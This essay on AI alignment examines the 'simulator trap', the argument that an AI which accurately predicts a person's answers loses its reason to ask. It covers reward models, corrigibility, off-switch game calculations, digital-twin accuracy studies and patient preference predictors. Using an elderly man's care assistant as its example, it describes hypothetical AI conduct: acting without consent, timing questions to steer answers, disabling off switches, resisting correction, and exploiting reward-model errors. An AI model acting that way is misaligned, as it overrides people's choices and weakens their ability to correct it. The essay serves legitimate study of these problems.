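# The simulator trap: why predicting a person's answers may not tell an AI what the person values

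## Background: giving an AI values by asking people what they prefer

The simulator trap is an argument against one way of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its values. Designers ask a person many questions about what they prefer, and the AI predicts how that person would answer questions that nobody has asked. According to the argument, this method gets weaker as the predictions get better. An AI that can already predict an answer gains nothing by asking. It can also predict every later objection and bring about whichever answers serve its goals. The answers then no longer provide a stable target, which would stay the same regardless of what the AI does, how someone words the question, or when they ask it.

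The term "simulator trap" has no known earlier use, though researchers developed the parts of the argument separately under other names. The simulator is a model that predicts a particular person's answers. The term is unrelated to the AI safety theory that language models simulate characters.

### Why designers ask

Writing an AI's values down directly can go wrong even on a small scale. Quanta Magazine retells the story of a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and punished it for hitting things with its front bumper, so it started driving backward. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same failure in a far more powerful system. An instruction to cure cancer without harming the patient would still allow a superintelligent machine to steal, kidnap test subjects and spread robotic laboratories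 across the biosphere.

Soares argues that adding prohibitions does not help much. In his example, a machine that maximises signs of happiness will build cheap mechanical dolls that smile. If dolls are forbidden, it may drug people, and if drugs are forbidden too, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly, because it is still maximising the same quantity. The example goes back to a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard accepts the criticism in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

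People are better at judging cases than at stating rules. Writing a rule by hand that picks out cats in a video is close to impossible, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled examples. Soares considers a similar approach for values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes asking people a large number of questions about what they want, training a model on their answers, and optimising the AI to do well according to that model. This is a form of value learning, in which the AI infers what people value from evidence and nobody has to write the values down in full.

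An AI's target is whatever its designers want it to bring about or satisfy. Technical proposals for value learning often take the target to be human preferences, but that target is less clear than it looks. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that the meaning of "human preferences" is often left at an intuitive level, and Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the standard concept of preference is inadequate as a definition of values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a rough definition of values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, once suitably corrected by reflection. So even a proposal to learn values by asking people treats their answers only as imperfect evidence of their values, since people have biases and often lack the knowledge a question calls for.

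### From answers to a reward model

Preference data usually takes one of two forms. One is a question with its answer, such as "If the test results are bad, who should tell you?" and "My daughter." The other is a comparison, in which a person sees two outputs of the AI, such as two draft replies to the same letter, and marks the better one. These judgements mix fact with value. A rater who prefers "rain falls from clouds" to a false statement about rain has expressed no deep preference, but the choice is recorded alongside choices about honesty or cruelty. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that the questions have to keep changing as the AI learns to do new kinds of things, because the model is only accurate where it has applicable data to generalise from.

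Designers then train a reward model, which is a model that predicts how people would rate an output. It takes an output and returns a single number, r. A common assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. A further round of training then adjusts the AI itself towards outputs with a high r, and the reward model can score as many outputs as needed without further human judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

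The attraction of learning from people's preferences is that it saves human labour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), adding about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations of play was enough to beat plain imitation in seven of nine video games. But *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) lists as a drawback of this line of work that people still had to answer many queries while the agent was training.

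A machine can also do the rating, which further reduces the work people have to do. The Atari researchers tried this with comparisons that a program generated from the game's own score, and these worked better than the human ones. Their human annotator had favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the agent got stuck there, repeating useless moves. Open-ended text has no such score, so a language model has to do the grading. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two outputs against a written list of principles and picks the one that fits them better.

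AI graders have certainly taken over some of the work of human raters, but it is hard to say exactly how much as of 2026, since developers seldom publish the split. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of the main approaches to alignment, treats Constitutional AI and RLHF side by side. Human raters are still used, at least in research on safety-critical tasks. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and Du have a person play inside a learned model of the environment, where nobody can get hurt, and train a reward model on the person's preferences among the results. The person also gives safety reasons for these preferences, which made the agent markedly safer when deployed.

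Like a simulator, an AI grader replaces a human's judgement with a model's. But it applies general principles or something like the judgement of a typical rater. It is not yet a simulator in the argument's sense, because nobody relies on it to predict what one particular person would answer.

### Correction and corrigibility

People's answers contain mistakes and training adds more, so designers want people to be able to correct the AI later. A correction is an act by which a person changes what the AI does or aims at, such as switching it off, reversing a payment, or giving a new answer that contradicts an old one. Soares explains why an AI might resist. A system that is still learning might currently give the smiling dolls a high rating. It may be able to work out that more training data would lower the rating and lead it to build fewer dolls, and that it could prevent this by removing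 the part of itself that learns. If it simply takes the highest-rated action, it may well remove that part.

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and does not try to prevent or steer it. Proposals for building corrigible AI exist, but *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) finds little progress since 2015 on defining useful corrigible goals. In that paper, corrigible goals allow changes that people request through designated channels. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, adds that a corrigible agent does not manipulate or deceive its operators, especially about features of the agent that might make them want to modify it. This requirement matters for the simulator trap because an AI could leave its off-switch alone but make sure its owner never wants to press it. Such an AI would accept every change people request while still influencing whether they request any.

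### One man's answers

Suppose an AI assistant manages the care and money of an 83-year-old man who lives alone. It books his carers, orders his medicines and pays his bills out of a pension and some savings. When he started using it, he spent an afternoon answering two hundred questions. He said that he wanted to stay in his own house, disliked fuss and wanted to leave something to his daughter. In March he has a fall, and none of the questions was about a night carer.

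What he says about the night carer will depend on more than the question. Write a(q, c, t) for the answer he would give to question q, in context c, at time t. This rule is his answer function. The context takes in the wording, who else is in the room, what he has just heard and how tired he is. For the single question "Should your savings pay for a night carer?", part of the function might look like this:

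| Context (c) | Time (t) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with the assistant, after a good night's sleep | March | "No, I manage." |
| His daughter is in the room and worried | The same day | "Yes, if it puts her mind at rest." |
| The assistant has just described a neighbour's fall | The same day | "Yes." |
| Alone, after six months with a night carer | September | "Yes, I wouldn't be without her." |

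The function has a value for every such combination, including the vast majority that never occur. His two hundred answers give its value for two hundred of them. The stored list usually includes the questions and replies but omits most of the context.

Circumstances can change what people say about their preferences. Hibbard reports experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers then handed them the chosen photo but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one. Many of the men cheerfully gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Recent experience also shifts what people say they value. Wording can matter too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that "Do you prefer A or B?" may get less accurate answers than the same question asked in the light of a particular argument. These effects should grow as the asker becomes more capable relative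 to the person answering. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a clever system trying to help a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the questions are set up the right way.

The notation needs a variable for time, t, because the AI acts between one answer and the next. Hibbard proposed that an AI should ask a model of each person to rate possible futures on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first version of the proposal, the rating came from the person as he would be in the future being rated, and Hibbard saw that the AI could then raise its score by changing the person. He fixed this by taking all ratings from the model of the person at the moment when the AI begins to act. In the example of the man and his carer, this means fixing t at March and ignoring what the man says in September. It is less clear whether this is fair to him, since by September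 he is glad to have the carer.

### The argument in five steps

1. A finite list of answers does not cover every decision the AI will face, so a simulator has to extend it.
2. An accurate simulator removes the AI's reason to ask, because it supplies the answer already.
3. The AI has foreseen the person's later objections too, so an objection, when it comes, may change nothing.
4. The AI can affect which answers the person gives, by choosing the question, the context and the time, and by changing the person's circumstances.
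5. Even perfect predictions of the answers leave open what the person values.

In the man's case, the assistant uses his two hundred answers to predict his answer about the night carer (step 1) and, confident in the prediction, hires one without asking him (step 2). He grumbles, as it predicted, and the carer stays (step 3). If it had needed his consent, it could have asked while his daughter was visiting (step 4). Someone who knew every entry in the table, and in all the tables like it, would still have to decide which entry to act on (step 5).

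A reader can reject one step and keep others, because the steps don't all depend on each other. Steps 2 and 3 depend on how accurate the simulator is. Step 4 needs only an AI with some influence over the person, although a good simulator would make that influence easier to use. Step 5 concerns what a perfectly accurate simulator would achieve.

Most of these steps appear in earlier work. Soares considered an AI that extracts preferences from its "model of the operator", which is close to step 1, and warned that any query the system makes will affect the operator in some way. The danger in step 4 appears in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) and, as the "human manipulation" problem, in the survey by Demski and Garrabrant. Their example is an AI that gives people a drug that makes them care only about the drug, since such people are easy to satisfy. For step 5, *On the lethality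 of biased human reward ratings* quotes and discusses the claim that the model that best predicts human answers also predicts their systematic errors, and so has learned something other than what people prefer. *The Specification Trap* has the most similar name but argues from general philosophical limits on encoding values. One of those limits, that data about behaviour cannot entail conclusions about what ought to happen, does bear on step 5.

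Three claims are easy to confuse: that a person's judgement is predictable, that asking for it is redundant, and that the person can no longer correct the AI. For example, a woman can predict with near certainty that her father will refuse to move to a care home. She asks him anyway, and he stays in his house because he refuses.

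## From a list of answers to a simulation of the person

None of the old man's two hundred answers is about a night carer, so the assistant needs a rule for predicting that answer from the others. Many rules could fit all two hundred. For example, he may want to spend his savings on whatever keeps him at home, or he may want to spend nothing on himself beyond the ordinary bills. Only the first rule predicts that he would pay for the carer.

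The number of such rules grows quickly. If the assistant faces only twenty yes-or-no decisions that the list does not cover, there are 2^20 ways, a little over a million, to fill in the missing answers without contradicting anything he has said. Asking him about those twenty would still leave later decisions open. Most of the million are silly, such as one in which a man who wants to stay in his own house also wants the assistant to cancel the heating. But it is hard to specify what makes them silly in a way that a machine can use.

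### Working out values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this difficulty the value generalisation problem. In the paper's example, de Font-Reaulx would much rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this, for instance by running away from one. More formally, a person's values are a function V that assigns a number to every outcome they care about, including outcomes they have never thought about. The person can reveal V for only some of these outcomes. An AI's estimate can match V on all of those and still be wrong about the rest.

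One way to fill the gap is to use data about other people, as a music service does when it recommends a band a listener has never heard. De Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for music but doubts that it works in general. Many decisions depend on circumstances so personal that other people's choices are a poor guide, and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedent. The problem also gets worse as an AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that nobody has told it about.

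His own solution starts from the fact that people predict each other's values quite well. Anyone can guess that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone wants, such as health. Many values are instrumental in this way: a person holds them because they serve other values. So an AI that knows some of a person's values, and what the person believes leads to what, can work out others. The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

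V(o) = r(o) + the sum, over every other outcome x that o affects, of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. Impact measures how much o changes the prospects of x, and in its simplest version it reduces to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

where P stands for the probabilities that the person believes in.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this would work for the carer. Suppose staying in his own house is worth 10 to the man and leaving it is worth 0, and he thinks a night carer would raise his chance of staying from 60% to 90%. That contributes +3. Suppose also that leaving money to his daughter is worth 5, and the carer's wages would cut the chance of that from 80% to 30%. That contributes −2.5. He also dislikes the fuss of a stranger in the house, so r is −1. The total is −0.5, so the assistant predicts that he will refuse. If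 he thought his chance of staying without a carer was only 50%, the first term would be +4 and the total +0.5, and the assistant would predict that he will agree.

The formula eliminates most of the million silly rules. But it needs his basic values and beliefs as inputs, and in a close case a small error in either reverses the answer. I expect it to do best on scorpions and catastrophes, where people hardly differ, and worst on decisions like this one, where a person's aims conflict. His beliefs may also be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless.

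### The pseudo-genie

A simulator can fill in a list of answers, and it can also replace the person in conversation. Two early writers on AI alignment, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about doing this in 2015. They began with a "genie", which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people and can ask its user questions before and during a task. Christiano proposed converting it into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would consult its user, the pseudo-genie does so with only a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the user's answer and carries on as if the user had given it.

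Christiano made two claims about this machine, and Yudkowsky (2015) replied to both. The weaker claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. If the first predicted answer matches the real one, both machines take the same first action and then face the same second question. As long as the predictions stay accurate, the machines keep taking the same actions, so the pseudo-genie causes a disaster only if the original would have.

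Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, on some conditions. One was that the user must behave the same way whether or not he has actually been asked the earlier questions. A man whose assistant has asked him about his care 99 times has had 99 occasions to think about it. If the assistant only simulated those questions, the real man it consults on the hundredth has had none of those occasions, and he may be much more surprised than the simulated man would be. In the notation of the answer function, the simulated questions changed the context c for the simulated man but not for the real one. Another condition was that the conversion must not give the AI new ways to steer its user.

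The stronger claim was that if the user behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the genie would have avoided. Yudkowsky asked who would find the error obvious. In his example, a person can look inside ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. This is obviously wrong to the person, but it was a reasonable guess from the AI's data. Similarly, the old man might refuse a night carer because one stole from his late wife, and nothing in his two hundred answers would have hinted at this. Yudkowsky argued for keeping people involved because mistakes that are obvious to them may not be obvious from the data.

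He also worried that small errors would add up. Suppose a user would say something important, such as "stop", in only one round of instructions out of a hundred. A simulator that always gives the most likely answer will leave it out every time and still be right in 99% of rounds. But if the rounds are independent, the chance that a real user says it at least once in a hundred rounds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A system could therefore score very well on single questions and still miss an important answer.

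A designer could deal with this case by having the simulator report probabilities and stop whenever a serious objection has even a 1% chance. Christiano had something similar in mind. He also thought most mispredictions would be harmless, since even a rough understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not want to die. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano differed mainly over how good the predictions would be. He allowed that complete coverage might be possible, given something like a molecular examination of the user's brain.

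### How to score a simulator

Language models have since let researchers measure how well a machine can answer for one person. The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The person and the model both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, and the person answered them again two weeks later.

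The model matched the person's answers 68.85% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The famous 85% result is the first figure divided by the second. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for AI copies of personalities, points out that the 85% is not a rate of raw agreement.

The simulator's accuracy is divided by the person's own consistency because a man may say "agree" one week and "disagree" the next for no particular reason, and it would be unfair to blame the simulator for missing one of the two. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 means the simulator matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later.

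But 1.0 is not the maximum score, and a high score need not mean that the simulator has captured anything personal. An experiment in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows both. The researchers wrote short accounts of complete lives, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time.

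The researchers model a person as answering from a settled preference some of the time and at random otherwise. If ε is the share of random answers, a person's two answers to the same question correlate at (1 − ε)². The measured correlation was 0.49, so ε is about 0.30. A simulator that got every settled preference right would match the 70% of answers that come from a preference and, by luck, half of the other 30%. Its total of 85% would exceed the 74% that people reach when they answer the same questions twice, giving it a normalised score of about 1.14.

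GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was given the same choices with no information about who was choosing. In its reasoning mode, its choices correlated at 0.36 with those of a random respondent, which corresponds to about 68% agreement. Dividing 68 by 74 gives a normalised score of roughly 0.91, while choosing at random would score 0.67. These tasks differ too much from Park's to compare the scores directly, but the results show why a normalised score needs a baseline.

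In a revised version of the study by Park and colleagues, run on Claude Opus 5.5, giving the most common answer to every survey question was right 59.3% of the time. A simulation built from a person's interview and survey answers together was right 72.8% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The simulation therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency. That is a respectable result, though less striking than the normalised score of 0.92 obtained by dividing 72.8 by 79.5.

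Better models may not close the rest of the gap by themselves. With the interview alone, the newer model scored 69.4%, barely above the 68.85% reported in 2024, although the two versions are not strictly comparable. The limit may be what people say about themselves in two hours. In their interviews, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on what people in general are like.

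Park and colleagues also had people play five games for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted a person's choices more closely than guessing the average choice for everyone. When people played the games again, their choices were noticeably closer to their original ones than the simulations' predictions were. This matters for an assistant that spends someone's savings, because that person's opinions about money may be easier to predict than what they will do with it.

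### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A model can be accurate about a population and still poor at telling its members apart. In the life-story experiment, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the choice that most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs, depending on whether it reasoned first. But on an average pair, about 20% of people truly preferred the other life. A model that follows the majority is wrong about those people every time, and asking it again does not help. When the researchers told the model each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes, its predictions did not meaningfully improve. The researchers say their study cannot establish whether such models reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

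The largest direct test of that question used "digital twins", language models that imitate one real person using that person's data. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans, covering personality, reasoning, money and well-known experiments on bias. On the questions they held back for testing, people's later answers matched their earlier ones with 81.72% accuracy. The twins reached about 72%, which is 88% of people's own accuracy. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

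In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, many unlike anything in the original questionnaire. They also gave the questions to models that had less information about each person, or none.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
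| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

In the accuracy column, twins given five hundred answers per person were almost no more accurate than those given fourteen demographic facts, and not much more accurate than those given no facts at all, so their good score owes little to the personal data. The correlations measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Here the personal data did help, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on some scale. If their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but both answers are wrong.

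The twins also resembled each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. On questions with a correct answer, the twins' answers tended to be better informed than the people's own. The twins therefore also misrepresented people by correcting some mistakes that a perfect simulator would have repeated.

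Park and colleagues looked for the same fault in their revised simulations. With only demographic facts, the simulation agreed with a generic model more often than with the real person, much as the twins had. With interviews and surveys combined, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time, so rich personal data can make a difference. But Park's test used standard survey questions, while Peng and colleagues deliberately included new ones, and the assistant must answer questions nobody has asked the man before. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found no real improvement.

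For now, this counts against the trap as a description of existing systems. The first step of the argument holds, because people do build simulators and use them to extend lists of answers. But steps 2 and 3 need a simulator far more accurate about one person than any of these. The studies also test a narrow kind of accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the 85% result concerns questionnaires and set tasks, and didn't involve long acquaintance or judges who know the person well.

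### Patients who can no longer answer

In medicine, people have seriously proposed letting a simulator speak for a patient. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and relatives often guess wrong. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex and background tend to choose. Some critics replied that treating a patient according to statistics about similar people does not respect the patient as an individual.

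A later proposal, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is meant to answer them. It would be a language model trained further on the patient's own material, such as interviews, questionnaires, health records and perhaps emails. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews and replies to all the published objections that P4's proposers knew of. Their own prototype is unfinished, but two of their critics, Starke and Jox, have built something similar by other methods. Its accuracy was up to 70.6%, about as good as typical estimates for relatives or better.

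Starke and Jox objected that such a model might fall back on the view most common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that can be addressed, and quote another commentator: "let's build them and find out". The twin studies suggest the critics were right to worry, because Peng and colleagues' twins fell back on the generic model. Park and colleagues' revised simulations give the proposers some support, because richer data reduced the problem. None of these studies involved patients choosing treatment.

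Other critics point out that small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer, that people present themselves selectively on social media, and that patients are often poor at predicting their own future preferences. Defenders answer most of these points by saying that human relatives have similar faults. I find this reply fair, within limits. Relatives are not a demanding standard to match, and some patients have no relatives to ask.

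Checking the predictions is harder, because an unconscious patient cannot confirm them. A patient who recovers may have changed, so his later agreement is not quite evidence of what he would have said before. The proposers' best suggestion is to ask healthy people what they would choose in imagined situations and compare their answers with the predictions. Where possible, they would also include patients who answered shortly before losing capacity. The hope is that a model that predicts these answers well will do as well for patients who cannot answer.

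A P4 is used when the patient can no longer answer, so its prediction is an alternative to a relative's guess and takes nothing away from the patient. The old man, by contrast, can still tell his assistant what he wants. One suggestion in the debate that is closer to his case is that a P4 could draft a living will while its owner is still well, and the owner could then approve or change its predictions.

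### When the AI searches for approval

All these accuracy figures are averages over questions that researchers chose. An assistant with a simulator could instead generate thousands of possible care plans, predict how much the man would approve of each, and carry out the one with the highest predicted approval. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how well this would go, because the search picks plans with high predicted approval, and a plan can get a high prediction because the simulator is wrong about it.

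Suppose that out of a million possible plans, the man would be delighted with 100. The simulator recognises all 100 and correctly judges 99.9% of the rest, so it wrongly marks about 1,000 other plans as delightful. If the assistant picks one of the 1,100 marked plans at random, the chance that he will be delighted is about 9%. Testing the simulator on a few hundred ordinary questions would probably not have revealed the problem. The wrongly marked plans may well be odd ones, such as selling the house to an investment company that promises to let him live there, because those are the least like anything he has answered questions about.

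The same thing happens with graded scores. Suppose true approval and error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and error makes up half of the variation in predicted approval. A plan that scores 4 points above average will then, on average, be only 2 points above it. Searching through more plans still helps in this model, but true approval rises on average by only half as much as the score. If extreme errors are more common than extremely good plans, a longer search increasingly selects plans for their errors, and the top-scoring plan may be no better than average, or much worse.

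Engineers call this over-optimisation when it happens with reward models. Early in training, people usually like the AI's new outputs better, as the reward model predicts. If training goes on long enough, the reward model's score can keep rising while people's ratings level off and then fall. The AI is then producing outputs unlike the ones that raters compared, so the reward model's scores are unreliable. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, for example, the AI learns to pad its answers.

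Even without a search, simulators can be wrong about how much one option differs from another, which an assistant has to estimate when it compares plans. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, reports a test on thousands of experiments in which readers saw different headlines for the same story. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to predict how often a typical user would click on each headline. The differences it predicted added up to only 39% of the effect among real readers. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated with their richest data, however, the typical simulated effect was about five times too large.

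The Spotify researchers corrected their predictions by fitting them to past human results. A straight-line correction still missed by a wide margin, but more flexible ones came within sampling error. Any such correction assumes that predictions relate to real behaviour in the new case as they did in the old ones. Researchers can partly check this assumption on past data, but not for a kind of option that nobody has tried. The assumption gets weaker as options become more unusual, and a search for the highest predicted approval tends to end at unusual options.

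To guard against over-optimisation, designers can limit how far training moves the AI from its earlier behaviour, or stop the search early and accept a merely good plan. They can also collect new human ratings of what the search finds, which for the old man's assistant means asking him about the plan it is most certain he will like.

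## Why an accurate simulation removes the reason to ask

If the assistant is almost certain that the old man will like a plan, asking him will almost certainly not change what it does. Decision theorists measure the worth of such a question by its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting at once. They calculate it by finding the best action for each thing one might learn, averaging the results according to how likely each case is, and subtracting the expected result of the best action available without learning anything.

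Information is worth having only if it could change a decision. Looking up a train time helps when trains run hourly, but not when they run every two minutes. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether real AI systems would meet those conditions.

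### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a plan whose value to a person is u, and doing nothing is worth 0. It tries to get the person as much value as it can, but it does not know u. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it. This is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot considers possible.
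- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

Suppose the person is rational, in the sense that she allows the plan when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Waiting then yields u in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so it is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

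E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is equally good only if the robot is already sure of the sign of u, because her decision then cannot change the outcome.

The result also holds only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about u. Lightning could switch the robot off too, but it would stop good plans as often as bad ones, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that models the person the same way, as a random part of its surroundings, never does better by waiting for her decision.

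For the old man, suppose a night carer is worth +10 if she is good for him and −10 if she is not.

| Chance that the carer is good for him | Acting at once | Asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If being asked doesn't bother the man, asking is the better choice in every row but the last. But he dislikes fuss. If each question subtracts 0.2 from the value to him, asking is worth only 9.7 at 99%, and the assistant does better to hire the carer without asking. The break-even point is 98%. By the same arithmetic, if predictions were good enough, it would be better to replace a committee of human overseers with its predicted verdict.

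The gain from asking depends on the stakes as well as the accuracy. In general, it equals the expected benefit from the cases where the plan is good or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that selling the house is right, and the sale would be worth +10 if right and −1,000 if wrong. Asking is then worth 9.9, about a hundred times as much as asking about the carer at the same level of confidence. As its predictions improved, a sensible assistant would therefore stop asking about brands of tea long before it stopped asking about the house.

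By this measure, today's simulators should leave plenty of reason to ask. If the assistant were right about carers roughly 73% of the time, as Park and colleagues' best simulations were about survey answers, asking would be worth 2.7. But the assistant has to decide whether to ask using its own estimate of its accuracy. If it is right 73% of the time but estimates 99%, it will stop asking far too early. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

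They also point out an important limitation of their model: the robot can learn about u only from the person's decision. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated AI and a sufficiently rational person. A simulator is such a source, because it supplies the person's answer without giving the person a chance to act on it.

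### When the person's answer may be wrong

If the person in the game makes mistakes, the machine has less reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because it can already drive correctly and the toddler pressing the switch would be little evidence of whether it was doing so.

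The old man sometimes gives an answer he would not stand by. Suppose this happens with probability ε, whether or not the carer is good for him. If acting gains 10 when the assistant is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, asking is better than acting only if ε is smaller than the assistant's chance of being wrong. When the assistant is 99% sure and the man misjudges 2% of such questions, asking is worth 9.7 and acting at once is worth 9.8, even if asking is no trouble. As the simulator improves, the man must be more and more reliable for asking him to be worthwhile.

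An AI can reasonably act on this. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer and act on her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders, though the paper still suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Too much deference is also a problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is very unsure what people want will ask so often that it is hardly useful.

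Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth asking if the AI knows something she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may then have an incentive to disable its off switch. For instance, the assistant's sensors may have recorded three falls that the man has forgotten. His refusal of a carer makes sense given what he remembers, but the assistant can't infer from it whether he would refuse if he knew about the falls. The assistant could tell him about them, but this only works if he believes it.

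Neth gives an example in which a small chance of error makes asking worse than acting. An AI called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If her answer is always right, Rob books only when the booking is good for her, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, there is a similar example in which Rob is confident enough to act without asking.

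Neth also distinguishes deferring, which is doing what Alice says, from learning, which is hearing what she says and then choosing. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Learning is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. He therefore has no reason to refuse to hear her answer or to change the plan afterwards.

He also argues that an AI may not value learning. Good's proof does not cover agents that give extra weight to the worst case, which sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. It also does not cover agents that work without precise probabilities. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic AI cannot be certain that it will update correctly. If there is any chance that it won't, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

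This second argument shows that a mathematical guarantee can fail, but not how often an AI would turn down information, and the situations where it would may be rare. The argument from misleading answers matters more in practice, since people often misreport what they want. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could have irreversible effects. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI halts climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange.

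### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI makes one decision about one plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known objection to this approach concerns an AI that expects to keep learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that has fully updated, meaning it has learned all it can about its target, and so sees no further reason to defer. Expecting to reach this state may be enough to make the AI resist correction now.

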